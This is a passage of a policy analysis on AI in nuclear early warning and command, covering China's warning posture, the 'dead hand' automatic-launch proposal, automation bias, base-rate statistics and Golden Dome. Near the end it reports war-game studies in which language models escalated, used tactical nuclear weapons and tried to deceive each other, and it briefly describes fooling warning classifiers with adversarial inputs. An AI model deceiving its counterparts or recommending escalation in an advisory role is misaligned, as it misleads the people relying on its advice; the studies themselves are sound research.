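China appears to be moving towards launch on warning, which Soviet planners resisted. The US Department of Defense reported that China probably made progress in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike", which Andrew Erickson (2025), an analyst of the Chinese military, describes as essentially launch on warning. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Launching after a false alarm would break that promise, although launching after a correct warning could arguably be consistent with it.

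According to the US Department of Defense, China probably expanded its warning network in 2024 and early 2025 with two more Huoyan-1 satellites, which likely carry infrared sensors. The satellites are in geosynchronous orbit and can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch. A command centre would receive the alert within three to four minutes. Large ground radars could then confirm the attack, as in the American system.

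China is also developing other parts of the posture. The report estimates that China has loaded more than 100 silos in three fields with solid-fuelled DF-31 missiles, which do not need fuelling before launch. In December 2024, Chinese forces fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, a skill that a prompt counterstrike would require. The report also notes that President Xi's dismissal of senior missile officers may be making the leadership doubt the force's readiness.

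These are American assessments of a secretive programme, and much of their language is cautious. Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle (2024), an independent blog, accepted that the previous year's Pentagon report had treated a Chinese practice launch as preparation for launch on warning, but noted that outsiders could not know what the exercise was testing. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, warns that the latest edition focuses on new information rather than repeating older assessments. If an earlier judgment is missing, the Pentagon has not necessarily withdrawn it.

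The reported detection times give a rough idea of how long Chinese leaders would have to obtain radar confirmation, consult and decide. If the alert reaches the command centre four minutes after the missile is launched, and China, like the United States in the earlier estimates, needs seven to ten minutes to carry out a launch order, the leaders would have 16 to 19 minutes for an ICBM with a 30-minute flight. They would have one to four minutes for a submarine-launched missile with a 15-minute flight.

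## Artificial intelligence in warning and decision support

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists who had designed Air Force courses on nuclear command, suggested that decision times this short might require a machine to respond to an attack. In *America Needs a Dead Hand*, published on Air University's website in August 2019, they proposed that the United States consider an automatic response system based on artificial intelligence (AI). The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. In a war, the system would detect the attack, select the matching response and direct the forces.

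The title refers to the Soviet Perimeter system, which detected nuclear explosions. The American system would have had more to determine, because it would have assessed an attack while the weapons were still in flight.

Lowther and McGiffin argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were cutting into the time a president needs to decide. They quoted a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. At five times the speed of sound, about 1.5 kilometres a second at high altitude, such a missile covers about 540 kilometres in that time. Launched from a ship or submarine, it could reach Washington but not the missile silos of Montana or North Dakota, so it threatens the president's ability to give an order more than the ICBMs themselves. An automatic system could send the order before Washington was destroyed, but so could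 a commander with advance authority of the kind Eisenhower gave.

The article listed three other options. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting ICBMs on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could put its own missiles close to Russia and China, so that those countries faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin admitted that AI had failed many times, that nuclear war offers no chance to learn by repetition, and that AI might ease the time problem only "to a small degree".

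### The replies to the 2019 proposal

In *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), the political scientist Michael Horowitz objected that the United States did not need such speed, because enough of its forces would survive an attack to retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin answered that a second strike means a first strike has already landed. That is true, but automatic retaliation would not stop the incoming warheads either. It could prevent a first strike only by deterring it, and submarines that would survive an attack already provide much of that deterrence.

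Horowitz also pointed out that no country has attacked another with nuclear missiles, so developers would have to train a warning algorithm entirely on simulated attacks. He worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A future officer in Petrov's position might not use his own judgment, he said, or there might be no officer in that position.

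In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) complained that critics had misrepresented his argument. He said the AI system was one of four ways to draw attention to a neglected problem. He argued that people also make mistakes, and that layers of safeguards rather than perfect individuals have prevented nuclear accidents. He correctly expected the limits of AI to recede within years, but better algorithms do not supply the missing records of nuclear attacks.

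Lowther thought that Russia and China would develop military AI without moral qualms, and that the United States therefore had to be first. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* examines how such beliefs can affect the risks governments take. A government that thinks its rival is ahead may deploy a system with less testing, even if the rival has built no such system.

Another article in War on the Rocks warned that a government could use an automatic launch system for aggression as well as defence. It might seize territory and then announce that the system would launch nuclear weapons if anyone tried to take the territory back. The threat would be more believable if nobody could be persuaded to stop the launch.

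*The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* (Reiner and Wehsener, 2019), the most detailed reply, moved the argument away from the decision to launch. Reiner and Wehsener used public sources to identify 99 systems in American NC3, which various estimates say has between 107 and 240. After interviewing specialists, they judged that about 39 per cent of the 99 could plausibly use deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from large amounts of data. Many of these systems handle radio signals and communications. Applying the same share to the highest estimate gave them more than 93 systems, though this assumes that the unidentified systems resemble the identified ones. None of the designers they had spoken to said they planned to use deep learning in these systems.

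Reiner and Wehsener asked how errors would accumulate if many such components passed information to one another. If each of 93 components made one serious error in a thousand operations, and the errors were independent, at least one component would make an error in about 9 per cent of the operations that used them all (1 − 0.999⁹³). Most of these errors would probably be harmless, since a radio can resend a garbled message, but an engineer who tested each component separately could easily underestimate the total.

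Five years later, Lowther and McGiffin proposed a more specific design in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A newly elected president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data and show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, which a president might switch on in a crisis after telling the enemy, the system would carry out that response itself. Several algorithms of different designs would perform each task, and a person would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

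The peacetime session is the best part of the proposal. According to Lowther and McGiffin, presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so they would first face the decision during a real attack. A president could hold a peacetime session without any AI. Automatic mode has the same weakness as the SIOP and the instructions that President Johnson replaced in 1968, because the closest match to an attack may still be a poor one.

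Requiring several algorithms to agree would reduce some errors. If three algorithms each detected 99 per cent of real attacks, and their errors were independent, all three would detect about 97 per cent. A person would have to decide the remaining cases, with less time left. But algorithms that analyse the same infrared image can all misclassify the same patch of sunlight as a missile, and their agreement would then trigger a launch.

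### What the United States has fielded, funded and proposed

No public evidence shows that the United States has built or plans to build an automatic response system. The existing warning system is already semi-automated (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*), and AI could change how it processes, checks and presents information. Much of that automation uses rules that engineers wrote, not models that learned from data, so it does not show that nuclear warning uses machine learning.

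Admiral Richard Correll, who took over STRATCOM in December 2025, has said little about specific uses of AI. Two months earlier, in written answers published in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, he promised to explore "all possible technologies" for NC3 but did not mention AI in his answers on NC3. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Correll said at the command's 2026 symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems, which he listed as a separate item from NC3 modernisation.

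The clearest evidence of AI inside NC3 concerns cybersecurity. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, cite cybersecurity as an area of continuing work in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). Correll told senators that Congress had set aside money for NC3 cybersecurity, though he did not say how much went to AI. A program that looks for intruders on a network could affect a launch decision without assessing whether missiles are coming. It might wrongly cut off a warning computer during an attack, or fail to detect that somebody had altered the computer's data.

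| Use | Public status in late 2026 | Relation to nuclear command |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automated launch detection and tracking | Fielded | Direct, but not necessarily machine learning |
| AI for NC3 cybersecurity | Work under way | Direct |
| AI for intelligence analysis and planning | Fielded and used in operations against Iran | Adjacent |
| AI forecasts of enemy military activity | Funded through an Air Force contract | Adjacent; no public link to NC3 |
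| One AI interface for Minuteman III maintenance records | Sought by the Air Force | Adjacent |
| Deep learning in NC3 radios and signal processing | Suggested by outside researchers | Proposed |
| AI that selects and orders a nuclear response | Suggested by Lowther and McGiffin | Proposed |

The headline of TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* can mislead, because the article is about maintenance. It describes a project to combine data from 60 disconnected systems so that technicians can keep old missiles working. That could make the missiles more reliable, but it would not change how anyone decides to launch them.

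STRATCOM is setting up an NC3 Innovation Alliance with companies and universities, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*. The alliance could lead to more use of AI, but the invitation is for innovative technologies in general, so it is evidence of interest in new suppliers, not of an AI programme.

### How a tool can change a decision that a person still makes

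John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). A government could follow that principle and still let AI influence nearly everything the president hears before deciding.

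The first step in the sequence is classifying sensor data. A model could learn to distinguish a missile's plume from a fire, a reflection or a space launch by how the brightness changes over time. Lowther and McGiffin consider this a good use because satellites have already collected a great deal of data. A better classifier would leave officers with fewer false alarms to dismiss. The danger is that if the model labels a real missile harmless, nobody may look at the signal again.

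Data fusion combines reports from different sensors. US Space Command now runs the warning sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the computer system that fuses their data, while STRATCOM remains responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system. Correll wants to add data from sensors outside the traditional warning network. More sources could expose an error in one of them. But if a model reduces them to one confidence figure, an officer may not see that the satellites indicate an attack while the radars detect nothing, a discrepancy the officer should question.

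Forecasting would move the decision ahead of any launch. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes growing American interest in "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes to stop missiles before launch. It reports that Rhombus, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for AI in strategic decisions, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate.

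A success rate of 78 per cent is a poor guide to how well a model predicts rare events. If the chance that an enemy is preparing a nuclear attack on a given day is one in 10,000, a forecaster who always says "no attack" will be right 99.99 per cent of the time. At the same odds, a model that was right 78 per cent of the time on both attack and non-attack days would raise about 2,800 false alarms for each correct warning. The published figure covers all kinds of predictions, so it does not show how well the company's product predicts nuclear launches.

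A false forecast could also be harder to correct than a false radar track. Officers can wait for a second sensor to detect missiles in flight, but a president who acts on a forecast attacks before there are any missiles to detect. The forecast would support the policy of striking first that Lowther and McGiffin listed as an alternative to AI. The New Republic quotes Shanahan's warning that using AI to track other countries' nuclear forces continuously could be especially destabilising. A government that thinks its submarines or mobile missiles are no longer hidden has more reason to launch early.

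Forecasting can also calm a crisis. Rhombus officials say their system once identified activity at Pakistani bases that India could have mistaken for nuclear preparations. This is the company's own account, but forecasting could plausibly help in this way, and it would work best if the tool were required to report innocent explanations as well as threatening ones.

A president with four minutes to decide cannot read raw sensor data, so the reports have to be summarised, and a language model could do this. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, War on the Rocks, 2024) gives the example of a program that detects a missile being fuelled. It could report "fueling", which describes what it detected, or "preparing to launch", which is a conclusion. The first wording might lead an analyst to look for more evidence, and the second might lead a commander to consider a response.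 A summary could likewise turn "medium confidence, no radar data yet" into "missiles detected", leaving out the uncertainty without stating anything false.

Generating options is the use of AI closest to the release decision. A model might quickly adapt a prepared plan to an unforeseen attack, and could show how many people each response would kill or which bases would be left. But a president with no time to ask why the model ranked one option first would probably rely heavily on its ranking. A list of strikes would also leave out the choice to wait unless somebody had required the model to include it. Depp and Scharre ask whether an officer may simply pass on an algorithm's recommendation. If so, a person would take part at every stage, but perhaps nobody would examine the evidence.

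### Rare attacks, unfamiliar signals and deception

Horowitz's point about simulated data applies more strongly to recognising a nuclear attack than to detecting a missile launch. Satellites have recorded many launches, including tests, space rockets and missiles fired in conventional wars, so developers have real examples of missile plumes. They have none of a large nuclear attack, with the jamming, damaged sensors and confused communications that would probably accompany it. A model could therefore be good at recognising missiles without having been tested on data from a real nuclear war.

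Testing cannot fully make up for this. If a system goes through n independent trials without a false alarm, the highest false-alarm rate f that is still reasonably consistent with the result satisfies

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives f of about 3/n. At this rate, there is still a 5 per cent chance of seeing no false alarm in n trials. Establishing a rate below one in a thousand half-hours takes 3,000 half-hours without an alarm, or about two months. Establishing a rate below one in a million takes 171 years. A simulator can generate millions of half-hours in a day, but these count only as far as they resemble the real world, and the simulator's designers may not know what they have left out.

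The Thule computer's rules did not account for the moon in 1960. A learned classifier would have a similar problem with any source missing from its training data. Unless its designers give it a way to reject unfamiliar inputs, it has to assign the signal to one of its existing categories, sometimes with high confidence. Engineers can check a rejection test only against unfamiliar signals that they have thought of or come across.

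An enemy could also look for inputs that fool the model. Attackers can sometimes make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. To do this to a warning satellite, they would have to alter what its sensor received, perhaps with decoy heat sources or a laser, or break into the data link. They could try to make real missiles look harmless, or to cause so many false alarms that officers stopped trusting the system. The attacker would need to know a lot about the model, so keeping it secret helps, but secrecy also reduces the number of outside experts who might find the weakness first.

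### What a confidence score means

The probability that a model displays can mislead even if the model works exactly as designed. Developers often train a classifier on similar numbers of attacks and non-attacks, because it would learn little from data containing one attack in a million. Its score then describes a world in which attacks are common. The correct probability P follows from

P/(1 − P) = [s/(1 − s)] × [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − t)/t]

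where s is the score on the screen, p the real chance of an attack before the alarm, and t the share of attacks in the training data. With t at one half, and the values of p from the earlier examples, the scores have the following meanings.

| Score on the screen | Chance of a real attack, calm times | Chance of a real attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0009% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% |

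Engineers can build this correction into the software, but they would have to supply p, the chance of a nuclear attack, which nobody can measure. An officer who saw "99 per cent" might take it as near certainty when the true figure was one in 10,000. A less misleading display would report how much the evidence should change the officer's previous estimate, and leave that estimate to people who know what is happening in the world.

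### Several tools that are really one

Depp and Scharre suggest extending dual phenomenology to software by requiring two AI systems with different algorithms and training data to agree. This would guard against a flaw in one model and force an enemy to deceive both.

Real independence would be hard to achieve. Two suppliers might use the same recorded launches, the same simulator and the same open-source code. Language tools from different companies might run on one underlying model, so that an intelligence summary, a warning report and a list of options all repeated the same mistake. As with SDI's sensors, even a small share of common errors would account for most of the false agreements. Two models, one analysing infrared data and the other radar data, would be more independent than two analysing the same satellite image, unless a third model combined their outputs.

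### Whether people would catch the machine's mistakes

Experiments and accidents both suggest that putting a person in charge of a machine does not guarantee an effective check on it. Field describes a study in which pilots said they would not trust an automatic engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator, they acted on the warning alone, and afterwards falsely told the researchers that there had been other evidence. The false memory is the more worrying result for nuclear warning, because an officer might sincerely but wrongly report that a second source had confirmed an attack.

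During the 2003 Iraq war, American crews operating the highly automated Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Depp and Scharre point out that people were in the loop both times but did not fully understand what the system was doing.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured automation bias on a larger scale in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in images as friendly or hostile. They then gave participants advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

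The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake, so the size of the effect may be quite different among warning officers. The curve still matters for training, because a short course that makes officers comfortable with an AI tool without teaching them how it fails could make them worse at checking it.

A more accurate machine can even increase the number of false warnings that reach the president. Let f₁ be the old false-alarm rate and r₁ the share of false alarms that officers catch, and let f₂ and r₂ be the same quantities with the new tool. Fewer false alarms get through only if

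f₂/f₁ < (1 − r₁)/(1 − r₂)

If officers used to catch 99 per cent of false alarms and now catch 95 per cent because they trust the machine, they miss five times the share they did before. The tool must then cut false alarms more than fivefold to be an improvement. If it only halved them, two and a half times as many would get past the officers as before.

Officers can reduce the machine's influence on their judgment by making their own assessment before they see its output. This takes time, but less if the officer and the machine work in parallel. Exercises could also include planted errors in the machine's output, so that officers practise disagreeing with it.

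### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues also tested how language models behave as national leaders. They simulated eight fictional countries, all run by copies of the same model. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tried five models and three starting situations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model safer to use.

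That study had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed considerably on the overall approach but differed on particular actions. The models' simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious, and describing the players as pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* describes AI systems in war games as "more trigger-happy than humans". Lamparth's experiment only partly supports that claim, because the results depended on the model and the instructions.

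A 2025 benchmark by Benjamin Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 expert-written foreign-policy scenarios. Some models recommended significantly more escalation than others, and their advice varied with the country they were advising. A ministry's choice of supplier could therefore unintentionally bias the foreign-policy advice it receives.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games, but full strategic attacks were rare. No model chose to give in, although some reduced the level of violence. The models also tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what the opponent believed. GPT-5.2 was much more restrained in games without a deadline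 than in games with one, which is troubling because a model advising a president might have to do so in four minutes.

None of these figures estimates the chance of nuclear war. The researchers chose the scenario, the available actions and the conditions for winning, and a different design could produce very different results. Escalation had no real consequences for the models, and their outputs may have followed the pattern of stories in which crises escalate. The researchers also had the models play national leaders, whereas a real decision-support tool would advise a person who could ignore it.

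The games are more useful for finding faults than for showing that a model is safe. If a model recommends a nuclear strike after a trivial change in wording, it has a defect that matters in any advisory role. A good result proves much less, because by the formula for test trials above, even 21 games without nuclear use would be consistent with nuclear use in 13 per cent of games.

A better test of a command system would give trained officers the same ambiguous warning, let half of them use the AI tool, and compare how often each group recommended a launch. The test would also need to include false alarms, missing data and a time limit. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation that Reiner heads, has been studying how AI might be used in NC3 and presented its work at STRATCOM's 2026 symposium. *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) describes the findings as emerging, so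 it is too early to treat them as a measure of how officers behave.

### The case for AI, and where it stands

Most published opinion is against using AI in this field. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reports a chatbot-assisted search that found several hundred works published since 2022. Their prevailing view was negative, mainly because of the danger of accidental escalation. The search left out articles by the American military and work on arms control, both of which might have included more favourable views.

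Past false alarms provide some of the best arguments for using AI in warning. A program that had learned what real warning messages look like could have immediately flagged the implausible numbers of missiles reported in June 1980. In 1995, Norway's notice of its research rocket launch never reached the Russian radar crews. A language model that compared every new track with all recent launch notices, in any language and format, might have found it in seconds. Either tool could show the officer a possible innocent explanation and the evidence for it, without needing authority to dismiss the warning. A mistaken suggestion would do little harm as long as officers kept checking the sensors.

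AI would also not get tired on a night shift, and it could check thousands of reports for contradictions while officers conferred. People miss things too, so a fair evaluation would compare the errors crews make with the tool to those they make without it.

How much time AI saves depends on which delay it removes. If it cut the warning crews' first report from minute 4 to minute 2 in the earlier timeline, the president would learn of an ICBM attack sooner but would still have only four minutes with confirmed evidence, because software cannot change when a missile rises above a radar's horizon. For a submarine-launched missile with a 15-minute flight, the president must decide by minute 5 to launch the ICBMs before they are hit. The earlier report would extend the time before that deadline from one minute to three, though some of it would be spent reaching the president. Faster assessment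 therefore helps most when the evidence is weakest, since the president would still have to make this decision on satellite data alone.

Depp and Scharre's 2024 article made a balanced version of this case. They thought AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making retaliation more certain, giving leaders less reason to hurry. They opposed any system that launches by algorithm and thought the United States should respond to faster weapons by strengthening its ability to retaliate. They also wanted the Pentagon to specify how much raw data an officer must see, and whether the person in the loop must analyse the evidence or is there only in case the machine fails.

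By June 2026, two outside experts had concluded that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. According to War on the Rocks, they said the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI to support analysis and planning in Iran. This is their judgment about the department's priorities, and classified work could contradict it. They did not withdraw their earlier argument about benefits and dangers, but their reassessment makes it less likely that a large AI programme for nuclear decisions is already under way.

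Nuclear and ordinary military AI are less separate than the budget categories suggest, because NORAD's staff also use intelligence when they assess a warning. An AI tool in an ordinary intelligence office could lead analysts to believe that an attack had become a thousand times more likely. In the earlier base-rate example, this would raise the apparent probability that a single alarm was real from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent, even with no AI in the nuclear command system.

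## Golden Dome and its links to nuclear command

The Pentagon has announced plans to use artificial intelligence to run a missile defence, but none to use it for nuclear launch decisions. President Trump ordered the defence in January 2025 under the name Iron Dome, and the Pentagon now calls it Golden Dome for America. It revives the Strategic Defense Initiative's idea of weapons in orbit that would hit missiles while their engines are still burning. It would probably use some of the sensors that warn of nuclear attack, and its operators answer to the general who assesses those warnings.

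### From the executive order to a smaller first stage

Before the order, the United States tried to protect its territory only against small attacks by states such as North Korea and against accidental or unauthorised launches. It relied on nuclear weapons to deter Russia and China, according to the Congressional Research Service. The order, published in the Federal Register as *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), set the much wider goal of defending the country against "any foreign aerial attack". It also promised to guarantee the country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike.

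Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for space policy, told Congress that the planned interceptors in space would attack missiles from the boost phase to midcourse, and those on the surface would attack in midcourse and the terminal phase. An "artificial intelligence-enabled" battle management system would connect both layers to the sensors (Berkowitz, 2026, *Statement by Honorable Marc J. Berkowitz*).

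| Part of the defence | Public status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Satellites in low orbit to track ballistic and hypersonic missiles | The Space Development Agency, a Pentagon body, is fielding them |
| Space-based interceptors | Companies are building prototypes; flight tests expected in 2027 and a demonstration in 2028 |
| Long-range interceptors in Alaska and California | In service; a successor is in development |
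| Shorter-range interceptors, such as Patriot and THAAD | In service |
| Command-and-control software | Tested several times; details withheld |
| Means of defeating missiles before launch | Ordered; absent from Berkowitz's list of main investments |

The first stage will fall well short of the order. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that by 2028 it would protect against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", and that the full version would follow by 2035. Defense Daily infers in *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* that the 2028 system could be the existing Alaskan interceptors with a few additions, including extra protection for STRATCOM and the Washington area. A spokesperson refused to give more detail, citing operational security, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. In scope,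 this stage looks more like the defence against limited attacks that President George H. W. Bush adopted in 1991 than like SDI.

Protecting Washington and STRATCOM would still matter a great deal to nuclear command because it could ease the fear of decapitation. Guetlein told senators that Golden Dome would "expand decision space" (*Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein*, 2026). As with SDI, this would happen only if the president trusted the defence enough to wait for better evidence.

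Defences around the capital would also have to operate among airliners, and a Patriot battery near Washington could kill people if it fired by mistake. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The Eastport Study Group's argument that SDI's space weapons would harm nobody on the ground if they fired by mistake does not apply to Patriot.

### Money and schedule

In 2025 Trump said Golden Dome should be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029. By November 2026 the Pentagon aimed to have an initial capability by summer 2028 and to complete the system in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

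Guetlein puts the cost through 2035 at about $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) gives $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon has not published its design, so the budget office priced a notional system that would broadly meet the executive order's requirements. Guetlein replied that this was not what the Pentagon was building. Both figures can be reasonable because they cover different periods and probably different systems, but the lower one may not cover the full defence described in the order.

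For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested $17.5 billion for Golden Dome, including $17.1 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a Senate majority pass spending without the other party's votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army and the Golden Dome Program*. Defense One's *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (2026) reported Guetlein's warning in August that the programme might not survive. His deputy, Marcia Holmes, was less worried in November because the programme still had money from 2026. That week, Senate appropriators proposed adding $9.4 billion through the ordinary budget and asked for an independent cost estimate. Congress had not settled the funding, and the Democrats, many of them sceptical of the programme, were due to take control in January.

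### What a few seconds of deliberation would cost

CBO's estimate can also be used to put a price on human judgment. The system it models would need 7,800 interceptors in orbit to engage ten ICBMs launched at the same time, according to the extracts in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. The total is so large because two shots at each missile require 20 interceptors close enough to the launch site at all times, while the others are elsewhere in their orbits.

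If the satellites cover the Earth evenly, the share of them within a distance r of a launch site is roughly

s = (r/2R)²

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. With r at 2,000 kilometres, s is 2.5 per cent, the Eastport Study Group's figure for a single launch site. CBO's ratio of 20 in 7,800 is only 0.26 per cent, which corresponds to a reach of about 650 kilometres. Real orbits are not evenly spaced, so this is a rough figure.

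An interceptor travelling at 8 kilometres a second, the speed assumed for SDI, would take about 80 seconds to cover 650 kilometres. CBO allows three to five minutes for the boost phase. If a satellite detects the missile 60 seconds after launch, 40 seconds remain to decide whether to fire if the boost phase lasts three minutes, and 160 seconds if it lasts five. In both cases, the decision must be made before the warning crews' first report, which comes at minute 4 in Blair's timeline.

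If the government allowed 20 more seconds for the decision in the three-minute case, the interceptor would have 60 seconds to fly instead of 80, and its reach would shrink by a quarter. The number of satellites needed varies with the inverse square of the reach, so it would rise by a factor of (80/60)², or 1.78, to about 13,900. At CBO's average price of $22 million each, the extra 6,100 would cost more than $130 billion, and they would need replacing about every five years. A government that wanted to keep the space layer affordable would therefore have a strong reason to shorten the decision or make it in advance.

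### Who may authorise a shot

In their written statements to Congress in April 2026, neither Berkowitz nor Guetlein explained who could authorise Golden Dome's interceptors to fire. The executive order does not settle the question either. Berkowitz also did not specify which parts of battle management would use AI, so its role could range from sorting radar tracks to choosing targets.

Major General Mark Piper, NORAD's deputy director of operations, has argued for replacing separate systems that depend on human-speed decisions with a network that can detect threats and respond in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. This does not rule out human approval, because a commander could authorise the network before an attack. Millisecond responses are also faster than interception requires, since an interceptor travels only eight metres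 in a millisecond. A 20-second pause would reduce its reach by 160 kilometres, so automating the calculations is easier to justify than removing every human check on whether an attack is real.

CBO assumed that each layer of its notional defence could keep operating if it lost contact with the national command. A layer could do this only if it had permission to fire in advance, or if a local commander had authority to grant it. The Pentagon does not have to copy CBO's design, but any defence meant to survive a decapitation strike faces the same problem. If only the president could release the interceptors, an attack that killed or isolated the president would also disable the defence against it.

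The first stage may postpone the hardest version of the question because its long-range interceptors would attack missiles in midcourse. Attacking them in the boost phase depends on space-based interceptors, which the United States may never deploy. In July 2025 Guetlein said engineers had proven the physics but had not shown that they could build the interceptors economically or in large numbers, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Guetlein Says Golden Dome Architecture Will Be Ready in 60 Days*. Defense One's *Space-based missile defense may cost too much for Golden Dome’s 12-figure spending* (2026) reported that by April 2026 he was telling Congress the interceptors might be too expensive.

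The Space Force has awarded contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to 12 companies for space-based interceptors, and Guetlein said in August that all 12 had passed the first of four demonstration stages. The Pentagon later dropped SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems from the competition for software to control the interceptor network because of weak results in early component tests. This account comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, as relayed in The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*. SpaceX is still working on other missile defence software.

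### What Golden Dome would share with nuclear command

Public documents show several links between Golden Dome and NC3, but seldom explain how information or authority would pass between them. GAO (2026) describes the new tracking satellites as a constellation of at least 300 to 500 that will complement the existing warning satellites. The table describes the other links, using information from the Congressional Research Service, DefenseScoop, Guetlein and the executive order.

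| Link | What is public | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Existing warning sensors | Golden Dome may incorporate the Space-Based Infrared System and the upgraded early warning radars | Whether the defence's combined tracks would influence the assessment of a nuclear attack |
| New tracking satellites | They will provide both missile warning and tracking | How much weight nuclear warning crews will give their data |
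| Data transport | The Pentagon is opening an operations centre for a Space Data Network that will support Golden Dome | Whether the network will carry nuclear warnings or orders |
| Command | The unit preparing to operate the defence reports to US Northern Command, whose commander also leads NORAD | Which centre would control which weapons |
| STRATCOM | It has a partnership with the programme, and the order gave it a part in assessing threats and listing places to defend first | Whether it would take part in decisions to fire |

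Joint Task Force-Gold, the operating unit, was formed in January 2026 and has about 100 people. US Space Command, which also runs the warning sensors, was previously responsible for missile defence operations. According to ExecutiveGov's *JTF-Gold Adds Cyber Defense Mission for Golden Dome*, the task force had a concept of operations by October but still had to settle the roles of three operations centres, two in Colorado and one in Florida, and did not know exactly which assets it would manage. These questions were open less than two years before the first stage is due, so the rules for firing may not be final either.

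*US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (Military Times, 2026) quotes Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who leads the task force, describing the aim as "any sensor, best shooter, right C2" (command and control). Any radar or satellite could then guide the best-placed interceptor. This would make the defence harder to disable by destroying one radar, but it requires many weapons to accept tracks from a common network. A false track that would once have misled only one battery could reach all of them, and possibly the nuclear warning centres.

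Guetlein also wants components that can operate independently, so that engineers can replace one without rebuilding the rest. The Eastport Study Group preferred independence for a similar reason. Independence is compatible with networking if each battery normally uses the network but can fall back on its own sensors. For the nuclear assessment, an officer's ability to see which sensor produced a track would matter even more, because otherwise one satellite's error displayed by ten batteries would look like ten separate confirmations.

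Hundreds of satellites could make some past types of false alarm less likely. Reflected sunlight, like that behind the Soviet false alarm of 1983, is strongest from particular angles, so a satellite elsewhere would often detect no missile plume. But most of these satellites would carry infrared sensors and receive software from the same organisation, so their agreement would not satisfy dual phenomenology, the requirement that two different kinds of sensor confirm an attack.

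It is also uncertain whether the satellites will meet their users' needs. GAO found that the Space Development Agency was not working closely enough with the combatant commands, which told auditors they did not know when, or whether, they would get the planned capabilities. Breaking Defense's *SDA must be more realistic about real risks in pricey satellite tracking* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had no reliable estimate of the satellites' lifetime cost.

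### How far this differs from SDI

| Point of comparison | SDI | Golden Dome |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide on boost-phase firing | From none to about three minutes in the earlier examples | About 40 to 160 seconds in the example based on CBO's figures |
| People's role | Raise the alert level and authorise firing in advance, after which the defence runs almost automatically | Not public for boost-phase weapons; officials want faster, more automated responses |
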